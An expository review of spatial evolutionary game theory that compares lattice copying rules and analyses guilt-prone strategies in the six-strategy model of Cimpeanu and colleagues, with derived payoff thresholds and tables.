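Dividing payoffs by b − c, so that R = 1 again, puts the two values of b in the guilt model on the same scale. Then b = 2 gives T = 2 and S = −1, and b = 4 gives T = 4/3 and S = −1/3. The noise must also be divided by b − c, so at β = 1, K is 1 for b = 2 and 1/3 for b = 4.

For b = 2, we can predict the outcome without a simulation. A C can never earn more than a D next to it, so the D is always at least as likely to convert the C as the C is to convert the D. The number of cooperators therefore falls on average, or at best stays level until chance makes a straight border ragged. Cooperators can do well by chance on a small lattice, but they cannot coexist with defectors for long at any β above zero.

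At b = 4 a border C can earn twice as much as the D opposite, so the argument does not carry over and the outcome has to be found by simulation. The noise level, K = 1/3, is almost exactly where Szabó and colleagues' critical T peaks, but that is about the only thing in the cooperators' favour. T = 4/3 is nine times as far above 1 as the critical value of 1.037 at K = 0.1, and the donation game is harsher on cooperators than Nowak and May's version.

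Hauert and Szabó (2025), in *Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices*, simulated the donation game with four neighbours, no self-play and the Fermi rule. They divided all payoffs by b and set K = 0.1. Cooperators survived only when c/b was below 0.0211, so the benefit had to be more than 47 times the cost. On the scale with R = 1, this limit is T = 1.022, even lower than the 1.037 for Nowak and May's payoffs. The guilt model has b = 4, so its c/b is 0.25, about twelve times the limit.

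Hauert and Szabó also let c become negative, so that helping benefits the helper as well. Surprisingly, some defectors still survived until that reward reached about 7% of b. A lone defector gives up the reward, but its four neighbours each lose the benefit the defector would have given them, so it still has a higher payoff than they do.

More neighbours improve the cooperators' chances, but cooperators still die out unless b is much larger than c. In *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations* (Fu, Nowak and Hauert, 2010), players have eight neighbours and copy only those who earn more. Cooperators in the donation game die out once c/b exceeds about 0.15, so b has to be nearly seven times c. Close to that limit, at c/b = 0.14, a cluster needs about 60 cooperators to have a chance.

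| Study | Game | Neighbours | Noise | Cooperators die out when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szabó and Tőke | S = P = 0 | 4 and self | K = 0.1 | T > 1.847 |
| Szabó and Tőke | S = P = 0 | 4 and self | K = 0.5 | T > 1.664 |
| Szolnoki and Perc | S = P = 0 | 4 | K = 0.1 | T > 1.037 |
| Hauert and Szabó | donation game | 4 | K = 0.1 (payoffs divided by b) | b < 47c |
| Fu and colleagues | donation game | 8 | players never copy a worse-off neighbour | b < 6.7c |

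None of these studies ran b = 4 with four neighbours and β = 1, and the critical value of b changes with the noise, so the conclusion for b = 4 is an extrapolation. But the margin is so large that unconditional cooperators facing only defectors would almost certainly die out on Cimpeanu and colleagues' lattice at b = 4, as they must at b = 2. Apart from the few cooperators that mutation keeps reintroducing, any lasting cooperation there has to depend on the guilt-prone strategies.

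Adding another strategy can rescue cooperators. In *Phase diagrams for three-strategy evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games on regular graphs*, Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009) added tit-for-tat players to a lattice of cooperators and defectors and reduced their payoffs for monitoring their partners. As long as this reduction was not too large, unconditional cooperators survived at every temptation value that still counts as a Prisoner's Dilemma, both on the lattice and on random networks with four neighbours per player.

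This also changes what one can conclude from the corners of a cluster. In Hauert's 2002 simulations, the boundary between mostly cooperators and mostly defectors was near b = 4c, and he considered this result largely independent of the copying rule. Roca and colleagues dispute this for probabilistic rules. Hauert ran his 51 by 51 lattices for 48 time steps, but they estimate that a lattice of that size needs well over 1,000 steps to settle. In their own longer runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the lattice gave cooperators practically no benefit under any rule except best-neighbour copying. They confirm that the growth of a small block predicts the outcome when players have eight neighbours and copy the best one. Under probabilistic rules, the outcome also depends on the initial number of cooperators, so it can't be predicted from a single small cluster.

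### How much a neighbourhood helps under different rules

Some better-known results seem more favourable to cooperators. In 2006 Hisashi Ohtsuki, Nowak and colleagues found that cooperators can prevail on a network if b/c is larger than the number of neighbours k. This condition assumes weak selection, in which payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom, and one particular copying rule. Under a different rule, the condition can change or disappear.

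Three copying rules are worth comparing. In death-birth updating, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, each with a chance proportional to its fitness. In imitation updating, a random player either keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, with chances proportional to the fitness of each player, including itself. Pairwise comparison is the kind of copying that the Fermi rule describes.

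Ohtsuki and Nowak showed that, for weak selection on a large random network where everyone has k neighbours, each rule has the same effect as a change in the payoffs of a well-mixed population. The sucker's payoff rises by some amount Δ and the temptation falls by the same amount. Roca and colleagues give the formulas for R = 1 and P = 0 (though with the names of death-birth and imitation swapped). In the donation game, cooperators then win if Δ is larger than r = c/(b − c), the measure of how harsh the dilemma is. With four neighbours, the three cases are:

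- Death-birth: Δ = (4 − 2r)/10. This is larger than r if r < 1/3, which means b > 4c.
- Imitation: Δ = (4 − 6r)/14. This is larger than r if r < 1/5, which means b > 6c.
- Pairwise comparison: Δ = −r. This is never larger than r, so cooperators lose at any b.

With k neighbours, cooperators need b > kc under death-birth updating and b > (k + 2)c under imitation. With eight neighbours, that means b > 8c and b > 10c.

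The rules differ in who competes with whom. In pairwise comparison, a cooperator competes with a neighbour it has just helped. In death-birth updating, the neighbours of a player who died compete for the empty place. On a square lattice with four neighbours per player, these competitors are never neighbours of each other, so a cooperator has not directly helped its rivals.

One number, called the structure coefficient and written σ, sums up how much a population structure and a copying rule favour players who do well among their own kind. Under weak selection, strategy A does better than strategy B if

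σπ(A,A) + π(A,B) > π(B,A) + σπ(B,B)

With σ = 1 this is risk dominance, and with σ = 3 it is the straight-border test for four neighbours. For cooperators against defectors in the donation game, the inequality becomes b/c > (σ + 1)/(σ − 1), and the values for four neighbours line up like this:

| Condition | σ with four neighbours | σ with k neighbours | C is ahead of D if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed population | 1 | – | never |
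| Pairwise comparison, weak selection | 1 | 1 | never |
| Imitation, weak selection | 7/5 | (k + 3)/(k + 1) | b > 6c |
| Death-birth, weak selection | 5/3 | (k + 1)/(k − 1) | b > 4c |
| Straight-border test | 3 | – | b > 2c |

The guilt model's lattice uses pairwise comparison, but its selection is not weak, so σ = 1 does not strictly apply. Putting Hauert and Szabó's limit of 47 into the formula gives a σ of about 1.04. This estimate is rough because they measured when cooperators die out, not when they overtake defectors, but it is far closer to 1 than to 3. So for C against D, the straight-border test makes the lattice look much more helpful than it is.

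Lowering β, which weakens selection, does not restore the protection. When Roca and colleagues applied the Fermi rule with eight neighbours at β = 10, 1 and 0.1, outcomes moved closer to those of a well-mixed population as β fell.

### Games where neighbours help or hurt

Whether a lattice favours cooperation also depends on the game. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Getting home is worth b to each, and clearing the road costs c. If both shovel, they share the cost and get b − c/2 each. If only one does, that driver gets b − c and the other gets b. If neither shovels, both get nothing. Each driver therefore does best by doing the opposite of the other.

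In a well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors therefore coexist. The share of cooperators settles at 1 − v, where v = c/(2b − c). With b = 2 and c = 1, v is 1/3 and two thirds of the players cooperate. Although this game should be easier for cooperators than the Prisoner's Dilemma, Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli found in 2004 that a lattice often lowers their share. With eight neighbours, cooperation was slightly above the well-mixed level when the cost was low and below it when the cost was medium or high.

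Fu and colleagues start with a 5 by 5 block of cooperators surrounded by defectors and track how it spreads. In the donation game, harsher conditions break the cooperators up into compact clusters with little border for their size. In the snowdrift game, cooperators form thin, branching threads and have more defectors than cooperators as neighbours. Just below the point of extinction, most clusters consist of one or two players. A lone cooperator with eight neighbours earns 8(1 − v) in their scaling and each defector around it earns 1 + v, so it can survive up to v = 7/9 (about 0.78). Above that, cooperators vanish from the lattice, although up to 22% of a well-mixed population would still cooperate.

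Other studies of the same game reached different conclusions. In 1996 Timothy Killingback and Doebeli reported that a lattice reduces the number of aggressive players in the Hawk-Dove game, which is equivalent to snowdrift. In 2005 Marko Sysi-Aho and colleagues found that cooperation gained and lost at the opposite ends of the cost range from those Hauert and Doebeli had reported. Roca and colleagues trace the disagreement to the copying rules. Killingback and Doebeli's players copied their best neighbour, Hauert and Doebeli's copied a random better-off neighbour with some probability, and Sysi-Aho's did not copy at all but chose the best response to their neighbours. Timing can also matter. According to EvoLudo's *Cooperation in structured populations*, if players cooperate with a certain probability instead of always or never, a lattice promotes cooperation in the snowdrift game only if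 they update one at a time.

Roca and colleagues explain the effect of a lattice by the difference between the share of cooperators in the whole population and the share among a player's neighbours. Clustering raises the local share for cooperators. In the snowdrift game, defection earns a higher payoff than cooperation once the share of cooperators among the players one meets passes a certain level. Clustered cooperators reach that level among their neighbours while their share of the whole population is still below it, so the lattice ends up with fewer cooperators than a well-mixed population.

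The same difference helps in the Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating is the better choice only if enough others cooperate too. Strategies A and B from the discussion of risk dominance form such a game, since A does better than B only when more than a third of the population plays A. On a lattice, A can reach that share in some neighbourhoods even if it is rarer overall, and spread from there. Roca and colleagues found that lattices promote cooperation in this game under all the copying rules they tried, although the effect was much weaker under the Moran rule, a relative of imitation updating. The gain was large with six or eight neighbours, but with four the lattice did only slightly better than a random network with the same number of neighbours per player.

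## Guilt-prone strategies and how they fare in a well-mixed population

Lasting cooperation in the guilt model depends on players who cheat, feel guilty and then change their behaviour. Their performance in a well-mixed population is the baseline for judging how much the lattice helps them.

### Guilt as a counter and a cost

*Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version of guilt that the later models share. Every player has a threshold G and a counter g that starts at zero. The counter goes up by 1 each time the player does something it considers wrong, which in these games means defecting. When g reaches G, the player can lower the counter, at a guilt cost of γ per step. This cost represents an apology or self-punishment. A 2009 design for military robots by Ronald Arkin and a colleague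 has a similar counter, and a robot that builds up too much guilt can no longer use lethal force.

In these models, a guilty player loses γ from its payoff after defecting and may then behave differently. Most of the results use only two thresholds. A player with G = 0 feels guilty after its first defection, and a player with an infinite G never does. Pereira and colleagues also tried values in between, where a player can defect G times before feeling guilty. Guilt still spread, but the largest guilt cost at which it could do so fell. With b = 2, c = 1 and ten rounds, this limit is 9 for G = 0 and 6 for G = 3. A higher threshold also means that guilt-prone players defect against each other for longer before they start to cooperate.

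Guilt seems costly to the individual, so it is not obvious why it would evolve. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, note that people who feel guilty accept punishment readily, sometimes punish themselves, and behave well even when they don't expect to be caught. It is notoriously hard to defend the explanation that a trait evolved because it helps the group while harming its bearer.

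Guilt, punishment and apology all lower the payoff from defecting, but in different ways. With punishment, another player gives up some payoff to reduce the defector's, so it works only if some players are willing to do this. With apology, in most of the models that Pereira, Han and Lopes (2021) review in *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, the offender compensates the victim, usually after a mistake. In the models discussed here, a guilty player loses γ and nobody receives it, so the partner gains only if the player then starts to cooperate.

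Tit-for-tat also responds to the partner, but to the partner's last move, so two tit-for-tat players who both began by defecting would go on defecting. The social guilt strategy, DGCS, defects first and then checks whether the partner feels guilty. Two DGCS players both defect in the first round, feel guilty, and cooperate from the second round on. However, DGCS stops checking once it starts cooperating. If the partner shows guilt but keeps defecting, tit-for-tat would lose one round and then retaliate, while DGCS would be exploited for the rest of the match.

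### Guilt has to depend on the partner

The 2017 paper by Pereira and colleagues compared two models. Both contained C, D, a guilt-prone defector that never reforms, one that does, and a guilt-prone cooperator that behaves exactly like C because it never has anything to feel guilty about. In one model, guilt-prone players felt guilty after every defection. In the other, they felt guilty only if the partner had cooperated or also showed guilt. The models were otherwise identical, with 100 players, ten rounds and β = 1.

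When guilt did not depend on the partner, the population spent almost all its time with everybody defecting, at every guilt cost γ tested. A player using the reforming strategy incurs γ, starts cooperating and is then exploited by a defector (D) for nine rounds. When guilt depended on the partner, a reforming player no longer reformed when it met a D. At b = 2, c = 1 and γ = 1.1, the population then spent about 67% of the time with everybody playing the reforming strategy and 30% with everybody defecting. At γ = 10, it again spent 100% of the time with everybody defecting.

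From the risk-dominance condition they derived a range of guilt costs in which the reforming strategy is stronger than both kinds of defector:

c < γ < (Ω − 1)(b − c)

The inequality gives 1 < γ < 9 for b = 2 and 1 < γ < 27 for b = 4. But the reforming strategy was the most common one only for γ between roughly 1 and 1.5 when b = 2, and between roughly 1 and 5 when b = 4. Guilt therefore usually fails over most of the range that the inequality allows, and the way a population leaves each state explains why.

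Rosenstock and O'Connor studied guilt through apology. In their model, players who intend to cooperate sometimes defect by mistake, 1% of the time in the main results. The baseline strategy, grim trigger, cooperates until the partner defects once and then defects for good, so a single mistake ends cooperation between two such players. The guilt-prone version apologises after a mistake, which lowers its payoff, and forgives partners who apologise. It competes with C, D, the plain grim trigger and fakers, who always defect but offer apologies that convince the partner with probability p.

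A guilt-prone population is evolutionarily stable if a few players with another strategy cannot invade it. When guilt is harder to fake, the population can be stable even if players give up less payoff to apologise. Longer relationships make it stable under a wider range of conditions. Universal defection is stable for all parameter values, so a guilt-prone population is never the only possible outcome.

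They then ran 10,000 simulations from different starting mixtures of C, D, guilt-prone players and fakers to measure how often the population ended up guilt-prone. Matches lasted 20 rounds on average, and the payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0. When fakers succeeded 95% of the time, guilt did best if an apology reduced the player's payoff by 0.4. At 90%, the best reduction was 0.2, and at lower success rates any reduction hurt guilt.

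An apology lowers the payoff of a faker and an honest player by the same amount, but it deters the faker more, because the honest player apologizes once and then gets a long stretch of cooperation, while the faker gets one round of exploitation before having to apologize again. The six-strategy model relies on the same difference, although its guilt-prone players defect on purpose rather than by accident.

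### Six strategies and their payoffs

The 2017 model left out the effort of finding out what the partner feels. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) added that effort as a social cost, γs, in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, a preprint of the later journal article. They put strategies that incur this cost into the same population as strategies that don't. In each strategy's name, D stands for the opening defection, G for guilt, C or D for what follows, and S or N for social or non-social.

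| Strategy | When it feels guilt | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| C | never | always cooperates |
| D | never | always defects |
| DGDN | after every defection | always defects |
| DGCN | after its first defection | defects once, then cooperates |
| DGDS | after defecting, unless the partner is a D | always defects |
| DGCS | after its first defection, unless the partner is a D | defects once, then cooperates; against a D it goes on defecting |

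The next table shows what each row's strategy earns per round against each column's strategy, for b = 2, c = 1 and ten rounds.

| | C | D | DGDN | DGCN | DGDS | DGCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.8 | −1 | 0.8 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| DGDN | 2 − γ | −γ | −γ | 1.8 − γ | −γ | 1.8 − γ |
| DGCN | 1.1 − γ/10 | −0.9 − γ/10 | −0.9 − γ/10 | 0.9 − γ/10 | −0.9 − γ/10 | 0.9 − γ/10 |
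| DGDS | 2 − γ − γs | −γs | −γ − γs | 1.8 − γ − γs | −γ − γs | 1.8 − γ − γs |
| DGCS | 1.1 − (γ + γs)/10 | −γs | −0.9 − (γ + γs)/10 | 0.9 − (γ + γs)/10 | −0.9 − (γ + γs)/10 | 0.9 − (γ + γs)/10 |

A player that reforms incurs guilt costs in only one of the ten rounds, so those costs are divided by ten. A guilt-prone player that keeps defecting incurs them in every round. The most important entry is D's payoff of zero against DGCS. D earns 1.8 against DGCN, which feels guilty about its first defection and cooperates for the next nine rounds whatever D does. DGCS keeps defecting because D shows no guilt.

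A DGCS player loses the social cost γs each time it checks its partner for this protection. Against D, it keeps defecting and checking, so it loses γs in all ten rounds. Against every other partner it loses γs only once, because it stops checking once it starts cooperating. Even a small social cost therefore greatly lowers its payoff where defectors are common.

DGCS also reforms when it meets a C, because under the rule of the 2017 model a partner who cooperates is reason enough for guilt. This conflicts with the description of the strategy, according to which DGCS feels guilt only if its partner feels guilty after a wrongdoing, and a C never does. If DGCS instead exploited C for all ten rounds and nothing else changed, the population would spend about 86% of its time in DGCS at γ = 1.5 and γs = 0, rather than about 51%, because C could no longer replace it.

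The same matrix appears in a conference version, *Co-evolution of social and non-social guilt in structured populations* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023). The matrix in the 2025 journal article by Cimpeanu and colleagues differs in nine entries. It subtracts γs from DGCN's payoff in every match, although non-social guilt should involve no checking. It also includes a benefit to DGCS from the cooperation of DGDN and DGDS, which never cooperate, and omits the guilt cost that DGDN should incur against DGCS.

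These look like misprints, because the article's thresholds follow from the preprint's matrix, not the printed one. For instance, the article states that DGCN beats DGCS whenever there is a social cost, but the two would tie with the printed entries. The Markov diagram in the conference version, which shows the time spent in each uniform state, also suggests misprints. At γ = 0.1 and γs = 0, the population spends 24% of its time in the DGDS state. With the printed entries, a lone DGCS would take over a DGDS population with a probability of about 62%, so DGDS could not last that long. The code is public as *Evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2025), so readers can check which payoffs the lattice simulations used.

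### Which strategy beats which

Risk dominance gives a threshold for each pair. For DGCS against D, the only positive payoff is what two DGCS players earn together. They defect against each other once, pay for their guilt once and then cooperate for the remaining Ω − 1 rounds. DGCS risk-dominates D if

[(Ω − 1)(b − c) − γ − γs]/Ω − γs > 0

which rearranges to

γ + (Ω + 1)γs < (Ω − 1)(b − c)

The social cost γs counts Ω + 1 times, once for each round against a D and once for the match with another DGCS. With b = 2, c = 1 and Ω = 10, the condition is γ + 11γs < 9.

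The benefit b does not cancel out here as it does in the contest between C and D, because a D gets nothing from a DGCS, while two DGCS players share the gains of cooperation.

In a population of only C and DGCS players, the two strategies differ only in the first round, when DGCS defects. Defecting saves it c, whatever its partner does in that round, but it loses γ + γs. C's payoff per round is therefore higher by (γ + γs − c)/Ω in any mixture of the two, and C wins if γ + γs > c.

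Like C, DGCN earns less than D in any mixture. The difference is [γ + (Ω − 1)c]/Ω per round, which at γ = 1.5 is 1.05, slightly more than the difference of 1 between D and C. DGCN's disadvantage does not depend on b, and it grows with the guilt cost γ.

| Pair | DGCS risk-dominates if | With b = 2, c = 1, Ω = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| DGCS and D | γ + (Ω + 1)γs < (Ω − 1)(b − c) | γ + 11γs < 9 |
| DGCS and DGDS | γ + γs > c | γ + γs > 1 |
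| DGCS and DGDN | (Ω − 1)(γ − c) > γs | γ > 1 + γs/9 |
| DGCS and C | γ + γs < c | γ + γs < 1 |
| DGCS and DGCN | never (tie if γs = 0) | never |

DGCS cannot outperform both C and DGDS at once, because the conditions for beating each are exact opposites. If guilt lowers payoffs enough to stop DGDS, it also lowers them enough for C, which never defects, to outperform DGCS, which defects and then repents. DGCN avoids the social cost but has no defence against D, so the strategies can replace one another in a cycle.

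DGCS beats all three kinds of defector only if its guilt cost γ is above c and its social cost γs is small. Cimpeanu and colleagues give the upper limit for γs as (Ω − 1)(b − c)/(Ω + 1), which is 0.82 in the example. This formula omits γ, which has to be larger than 1 + γs/9 in the example. Including it lowers the limit to 0.72.

### The first guilt-prone player among defectors

At γ = 1.5 and γs = 0.5, the sum γ + 11γs is 7, well below 9, so DGCS risk-dominates D. Yet at these values the population spends almost all its time with everyone defecting.

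The reason is that a new strategy starts with one player, not with half the population. A lone DGCS among 99 defectors earns −γs, and each D earns zero. If there are k DGCS players among 100, each of them earns on average

[(k − 1)v − (100 − k)γs]/99

where v is what two DGCS players earn with each other. At γ = 1.5, v is 0.74 for γs = 0.1 and 0.70 for γs = 0.5. The defectors still earn zero. DGCS overtakes them at 13 players in the first case and at 43 in the second. Until then, the new strategy has to grow by luck, with each step more likely to go backwards than forwards.

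The table lists these barriers alongside the shares of time from the conference version's diagram, for b = 2, c = 1, ten rounds, γ = 1.5 and β = 1.

| Social cost γs | DGCS players needed to out-earn D | Chance that a lone DGCS takes over from D | Time in DGCS | Time in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6.5% | 51% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 2.2% | 24% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 43 | about 1 in 900,000 | 0% | 100% |

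The preprint's matrix, combined with the payoff formula in the papers, reproduces the two columns on the right to within two percentage points.

Once established, DGCS does not last long enough to make up for the barrier of 43 players. At γs = 0.5, a lone D takes over a DGCS population only about once in ten billion attempts, so the risk-dominance comparison correctly predicts that D is less likely to take over DGCS than the reverse. But a lone C is slightly better off than the DGCS players around it and takes over about 9% of the time. D then soon replaces C, and a lone DGCS player takes over a D population only about once in 900,000 attempts.

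At γs = 0, transitions between D and DGCS are more balanced. A lone C takes over a DGCS population 4.7% of the time. A lone DGCN, which earns exactly as much as a DGCS because checking doesn't reduce the payoff, takes over by drift 1% of the time, and D then replaces it. Together, these two routes out of DGCS are about as likely to succeed as the single route out of D, at 6.5%, so the population spends almost equal time in the two states. Since reformed players cooperate in nine rounds out of ten, about half of all moves are cooperative.

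Most of the effect of b comes from lowering the barrier. At b = 4, two DGCS players earn so much more together that 5 of them are enough to overcome it at γs = 0.1, and 18 at γs = 0.5. At γs = 0.5, the chance of a takeover rises from about 1 in 900,000 to about 1 in 1,150. The chance of moving from DGCS to C stays almost the same, because the payoff difference between those two does not depend on b. These results fit the finding by Cimpeanu and colleagues that cooperation is higher at b = 4 than at b = 2.

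A takeover is also less likely in a larger population. The barrier is roughly a fixed fraction of the population, about 12% at b = 2 and γs = 0.1, so the new strategy must spread to more players by chance to cross it. With 1,000 players instead of 100, the probability of a takeover falls from 2.2% to about 1 in 35,000. The results for costly social guilt, which are reported only for N = 100, therefore apply to small populations.

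When γs is above zero, the game between D and DGCS is a Stag Hunt, and DGCS fails to spread because the first DGCS players rarely meet one another.

### Why cooperation peaks near γ = c

Cimpeanu and colleagues find that DGCS and cooperation are both most common when the guilt cost is close to the cost of cooperating, provided the social cost is small. One strategy benefits when the guilt cost is below that value, and another benefits when it is above.

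When the guilt cost is below c, DGDN and DGDS can exploit DGCS. They feel guilty but defect again, while DGCS accepts their guilt as genuine, reforms and cooperates with them for nine rounds. A guilt cost of only 0.1 is low enough for them to bear every round. In the diagram for γ = 0.1 and γs = 0, the population spends 52% of the time in D, 24% in DGDS, 21% in DGDN and only 3% in DGCS.

Above c, C benefits because it cooperates in every round and so never incurs guilt. But D soon takes over a population of Cs.

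The peak is so close to c because the two gaps change at very different speeds. DGDN is ahead of DGCS by

[(Ω − 1)(c − γ) + γs]/Ω

while C is ahead of DGCS by (γ + γs − c)/Ω. With ten rounds, raising γ by 1 moves the first gap by 0.9 and the second by only 0.1, because DGDN pays its guilt nine rounds more often than DGCS does. Just above c, DGDN is already shut out and C has hardly any advantage yet.

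With b = 2 and γs = 0, a lone DGDN takes over a population of DGCS 37% of the time at γ = 0.5. At γ = 1.1, its chance is below one in ten thousand, while a lone C takes over about 1.4% of the time, not much more than the 1% expected if payoffs didn't matter. At γ = 1.5, a lone C takes over 4.7% of the time. Raising the guilt cost further brings no more protection and only speeds up the shift to C and then D.

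Neither formula contains the benefit b, which is probably why the best guilt cost in the 2017 model hardly depended on b once b exceeded about 1.5c. The best guilt cost did rise with the number of rounds. This also fits the formulas, because the advantage of C is divided by Ω and so shrinks as matches get longer.

The peak depends, however, on the assumption that a player can show guilt only by losing γ from its payoff. DGDN fakes guilt but fails because it still loses γ. A defector that could display guilt without this loss would earn 1.8 per round from DGCS, just as D does from DGCN. At γ = 1.5 and γs = 0, it would be ahead of DGCS by 1.05 in any mixture of the two, and a single one would take over a DGCS population with a probability of about two-thirds. Raising γ would widen its lead. Rosenstock and O'Connor vary how often false apologies succeed and how much payoff they take away, and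 find that guilt does better the harder it is to fake. The six-strategy model has no defector that can fake guilt without losing γ. It also leaves out mistakes, so a DGCS player never misjudges its partner.

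## Guilt-prone players on the square lattice

DGCS players do well with each other, but in a well-mixed population the first few rarely meet each other, and they lose the social cost γs every time they check a defector. On a lattice, a player's imitators are its neighbors. Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated all six strategies on a square lattice to measure how much this matters.

### The simulation

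Each of the 900 players on the 30 by 30 lattice starts with one of the six strategies, chosen with equal probability, so about 150 players start with each. In every step, players play a ten-round match with each of their four neighbours, add up their payoffs and then copy strategies by the Fermi rule with β = 1. A run lasts a million steps. Cimpeanu and colleagues averaged the strategy shares over the last 100,000 steps, and then over 30 runs for each combination of costs. Their conference version gives lattice results for social costs γs of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 and guilt costs γ from 0 to 10, at b = 2 and b = 4.

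This random start favours defectors. At b = 2, γ = 1.5 and γs = 0.1, under the preprint's payoffs, an average D scores about 2.5 in the first step, compared with 0.1 for DGCS, −0.3 for C and −0.5 for DGCN. The two guilt-prone strategies that never reform, DGDS and DGDN, score −1.7 and −2.3. But D earns only from its C and DGCN neighbours, 2 per round from each C and 1.8 from each DGCN, so its payoff falls as those neighbours switch to defection.

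### Which strategies win

At b = 2 and a social cost of 0 or 0.1, DGCS dominates for guilt costs between about 1 and 8, and C sometimes appears too. At b = 4, C dominates over a wide range of guilt and social costs, and DGCS dominates only when the guilt cost is high. Some DGCN players survive at intermediate guilt costs when γs is 0.1, 0.5 or 1, though DGCN never lasts in the well-mixed population. Cimpeanu and colleagues find significantly more cooperation on the lattice than in the well-mixed population, and over a wider range of costs.

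Lattice and well-mixed populations differ greatly in the middle of the range where DGCS dominates on the lattice. For example, at b = 2, γ = 4 and γs = 0, the method for rare mutations shows a well-mixed population of 100 spending about 78% of its time in the D state and about 16% in the DGCS state. The guilt cost is far above c, so C easily replaces DGCS, and D then replaces C.

On scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many more links than the other nodes, the results at b = 2 were similar to those on the lattice, with slightly less cooperation at γs = 0.5. At b = 4 there was more cooperation than on the lattice, and DGCN was abundant at every cost tested.

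Cimpeanu and colleagues also recorded the average mix of strategies around each type of player, using a typical run for each of three parameter settings (b = 2, γ = 4, γs = 0; b = 4, γ = 1, γs = 1; b = 4, γ = 7, γs = 0). If players were placed at random, this mix would match the strategy shares in the whole population. They report that clusters protect cooperators better against defectors, and that DGCN and DGCS players often survive among their own type and among cooperators.

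Patches alone are weak evidence of protection, because players who copy at random form them too. Where possible, Cimpeanu and colleagues also selected runs in which several strategies coexisted, so these runs don't show how common coexistence is.

They count γs = 1 among the social costs low enough for this kind of coexistence, although it equals the cost of cooperating. It is tolerable because DGCS players incur it only once in a match with each other. At b = 4 and γ = 1, two of them still earn 2.5 each per round, compared with 3 each for two Cs. Against a D, a DGCS loses 1 in every round.

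### The border between DGCS and D

Cimpeanu and colleagues attribute their results to clustering but don't derive any thresholds for the lattice. The thresholds below come from putting the payoffs in their preprint into the straight-border test.

Two DGCS players earn v = [(Ω − 1)(b − c) − γ − γs]/Ω per round from each other. A DGCS on a straight border has three DGCS neighbours and one D, and earns 3v − γs. The D opposite earns nothing from its three D neighbours and nothing from the DGCS, which keeps defecting against it. DGCS is therefore ahead if 3v > γs, or

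γ + (1 + Ω/3)γs < (Ω − 1)(b − c)

With ten rounds, the weight on the social cost is 4.33, compared with 11 in the risk-dominance condition for the well-mixed population. The weight is lower on the lattice because DGCS meets a D in only one match out of four, instead of half the time.

A ragged border does much less damage to DGCS than to C. A D gains from every C it touches, but a D surrounded by DGCS players earns exactly as much as one surrounded by Ds, namely nothing. The outcome then depends only on how many DGCS neighbours the DGCS player has. If it has n of them, it is ahead when nv > (4 − n)γs, or

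γ + [1 + Ω(4 − n)/n]γs < (Ω − 1)(b − c)

For n = 2, the case of a corner, the weight is again 11 and the condition is identical to risk dominance, because half of the corner player's neighbours are Ds, just as half of its partners are Ds in the risk-dominance comparison. For n = 1, the weight is 31.

The next table uses these conditions to show how high the guilt cost γ can be before D earns more than DGCS, for c = 1 and ten rounds.

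| Social cost γs | b = 2, straight border (n = 3) | b = 2, corner (n = 2) | b = 2, one DGCS neighbour | b = 4, straight border | b = 4, corner | b = 4, one DGCS neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 23.9 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 3.5 | never ahead | 24.8 | 21.5 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 4.7 | never ahead | never ahead | 22.7 | 16 | never ahead |
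| 2 | 0.3 | never ahead | never ahead | 18.3 | 5 | never ahead |

Without a social cost, a DGCS with at least one DGCS neighbour earns more than any D it faces, as long as γ is below 9 at b = 2. This fits the simulated range, which ends at about 8, since the lead becomes too small near 9 to have much effect. At γ = 8, a DGCS on a straight border earns 0.3, and the D opposite copies it only 57% of the time.

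At γs = 0.5, the limit at a straight border is 6.8, which overstates the strength of DGCS. When b = 2, DGCS dominates only at the two smaller social costs. The limit at a corner is 3.5, and a DGCS player with a single DGCS neighbour always earns less than a D player.

At b = 4, DGCS is ahead of D on straight borders and at corners for nearly every combination of costs in the simulations. The exception is γs = 2, where DGCS is no longer ahead at corners once γ exceeds 5. Defectors are therefore much less of a threat to DGCS at b = 4, which makes it more surprising that C dominates there so often.

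### Small groups that can grow

The lattice also changes how DGCS begins to spread. In the well-mixed population of 100, at b = 2 and γ = 1.5, DGCS needed 13 players to earn more than D at γs = 0.1 and 43 at γs = 0.5. For the same costs, the next table shows what a DGCS player earns in small groups surrounded by Ds, and how often a neighbouring D copies that player when the two are compared. Every D earns zero.

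| Position of the DGCS player | Payoff, γs = 0.1 | D copies it | Payoff, γs = 0.5 | D copies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | −0.4 | 40% | −2 | 12% |
| One of two neighbours | 0.44 | 61% | −0.8 | 31% |
| In a 2 by 2 block | 1.28 | 78% | 0.4 | 60% |
| On a straight border | 2.12 | 89% | 1.6 | 83% |

Two adjacent guilt-prone (DGCS) players are enough to earn more than the defectors next to them when γs = 0.1, and a block of four is enough when γs = 0.5. But cooperators in a 2 by 2 block earn less than the defectors next to them when b = 2.

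When a DGCS and a D face each other, each is equally likely to make the comparison, so the percentages also show how a group tends to change. About 40% of the time, a lone DGCS at γs = 0.1 gains a second player before it disappears. If players update one at a time, it grows to a group of four about a quarter of the time, compared with only about 2% of the time at γs = 0.5.

At γs = 0.5, a block of four DGCS players isn't guaranteed to grow. A fifth player who joins a 2 by 2 block has only one DGCS neighbour, earns −0.8 and will probably switch back. If another player joins beside it before it does, the group becomes a 2 by 3 rectangle in which everyone earns at least 0.4. The block therefore tends to grow a whole side at a time, after many failed attempts.

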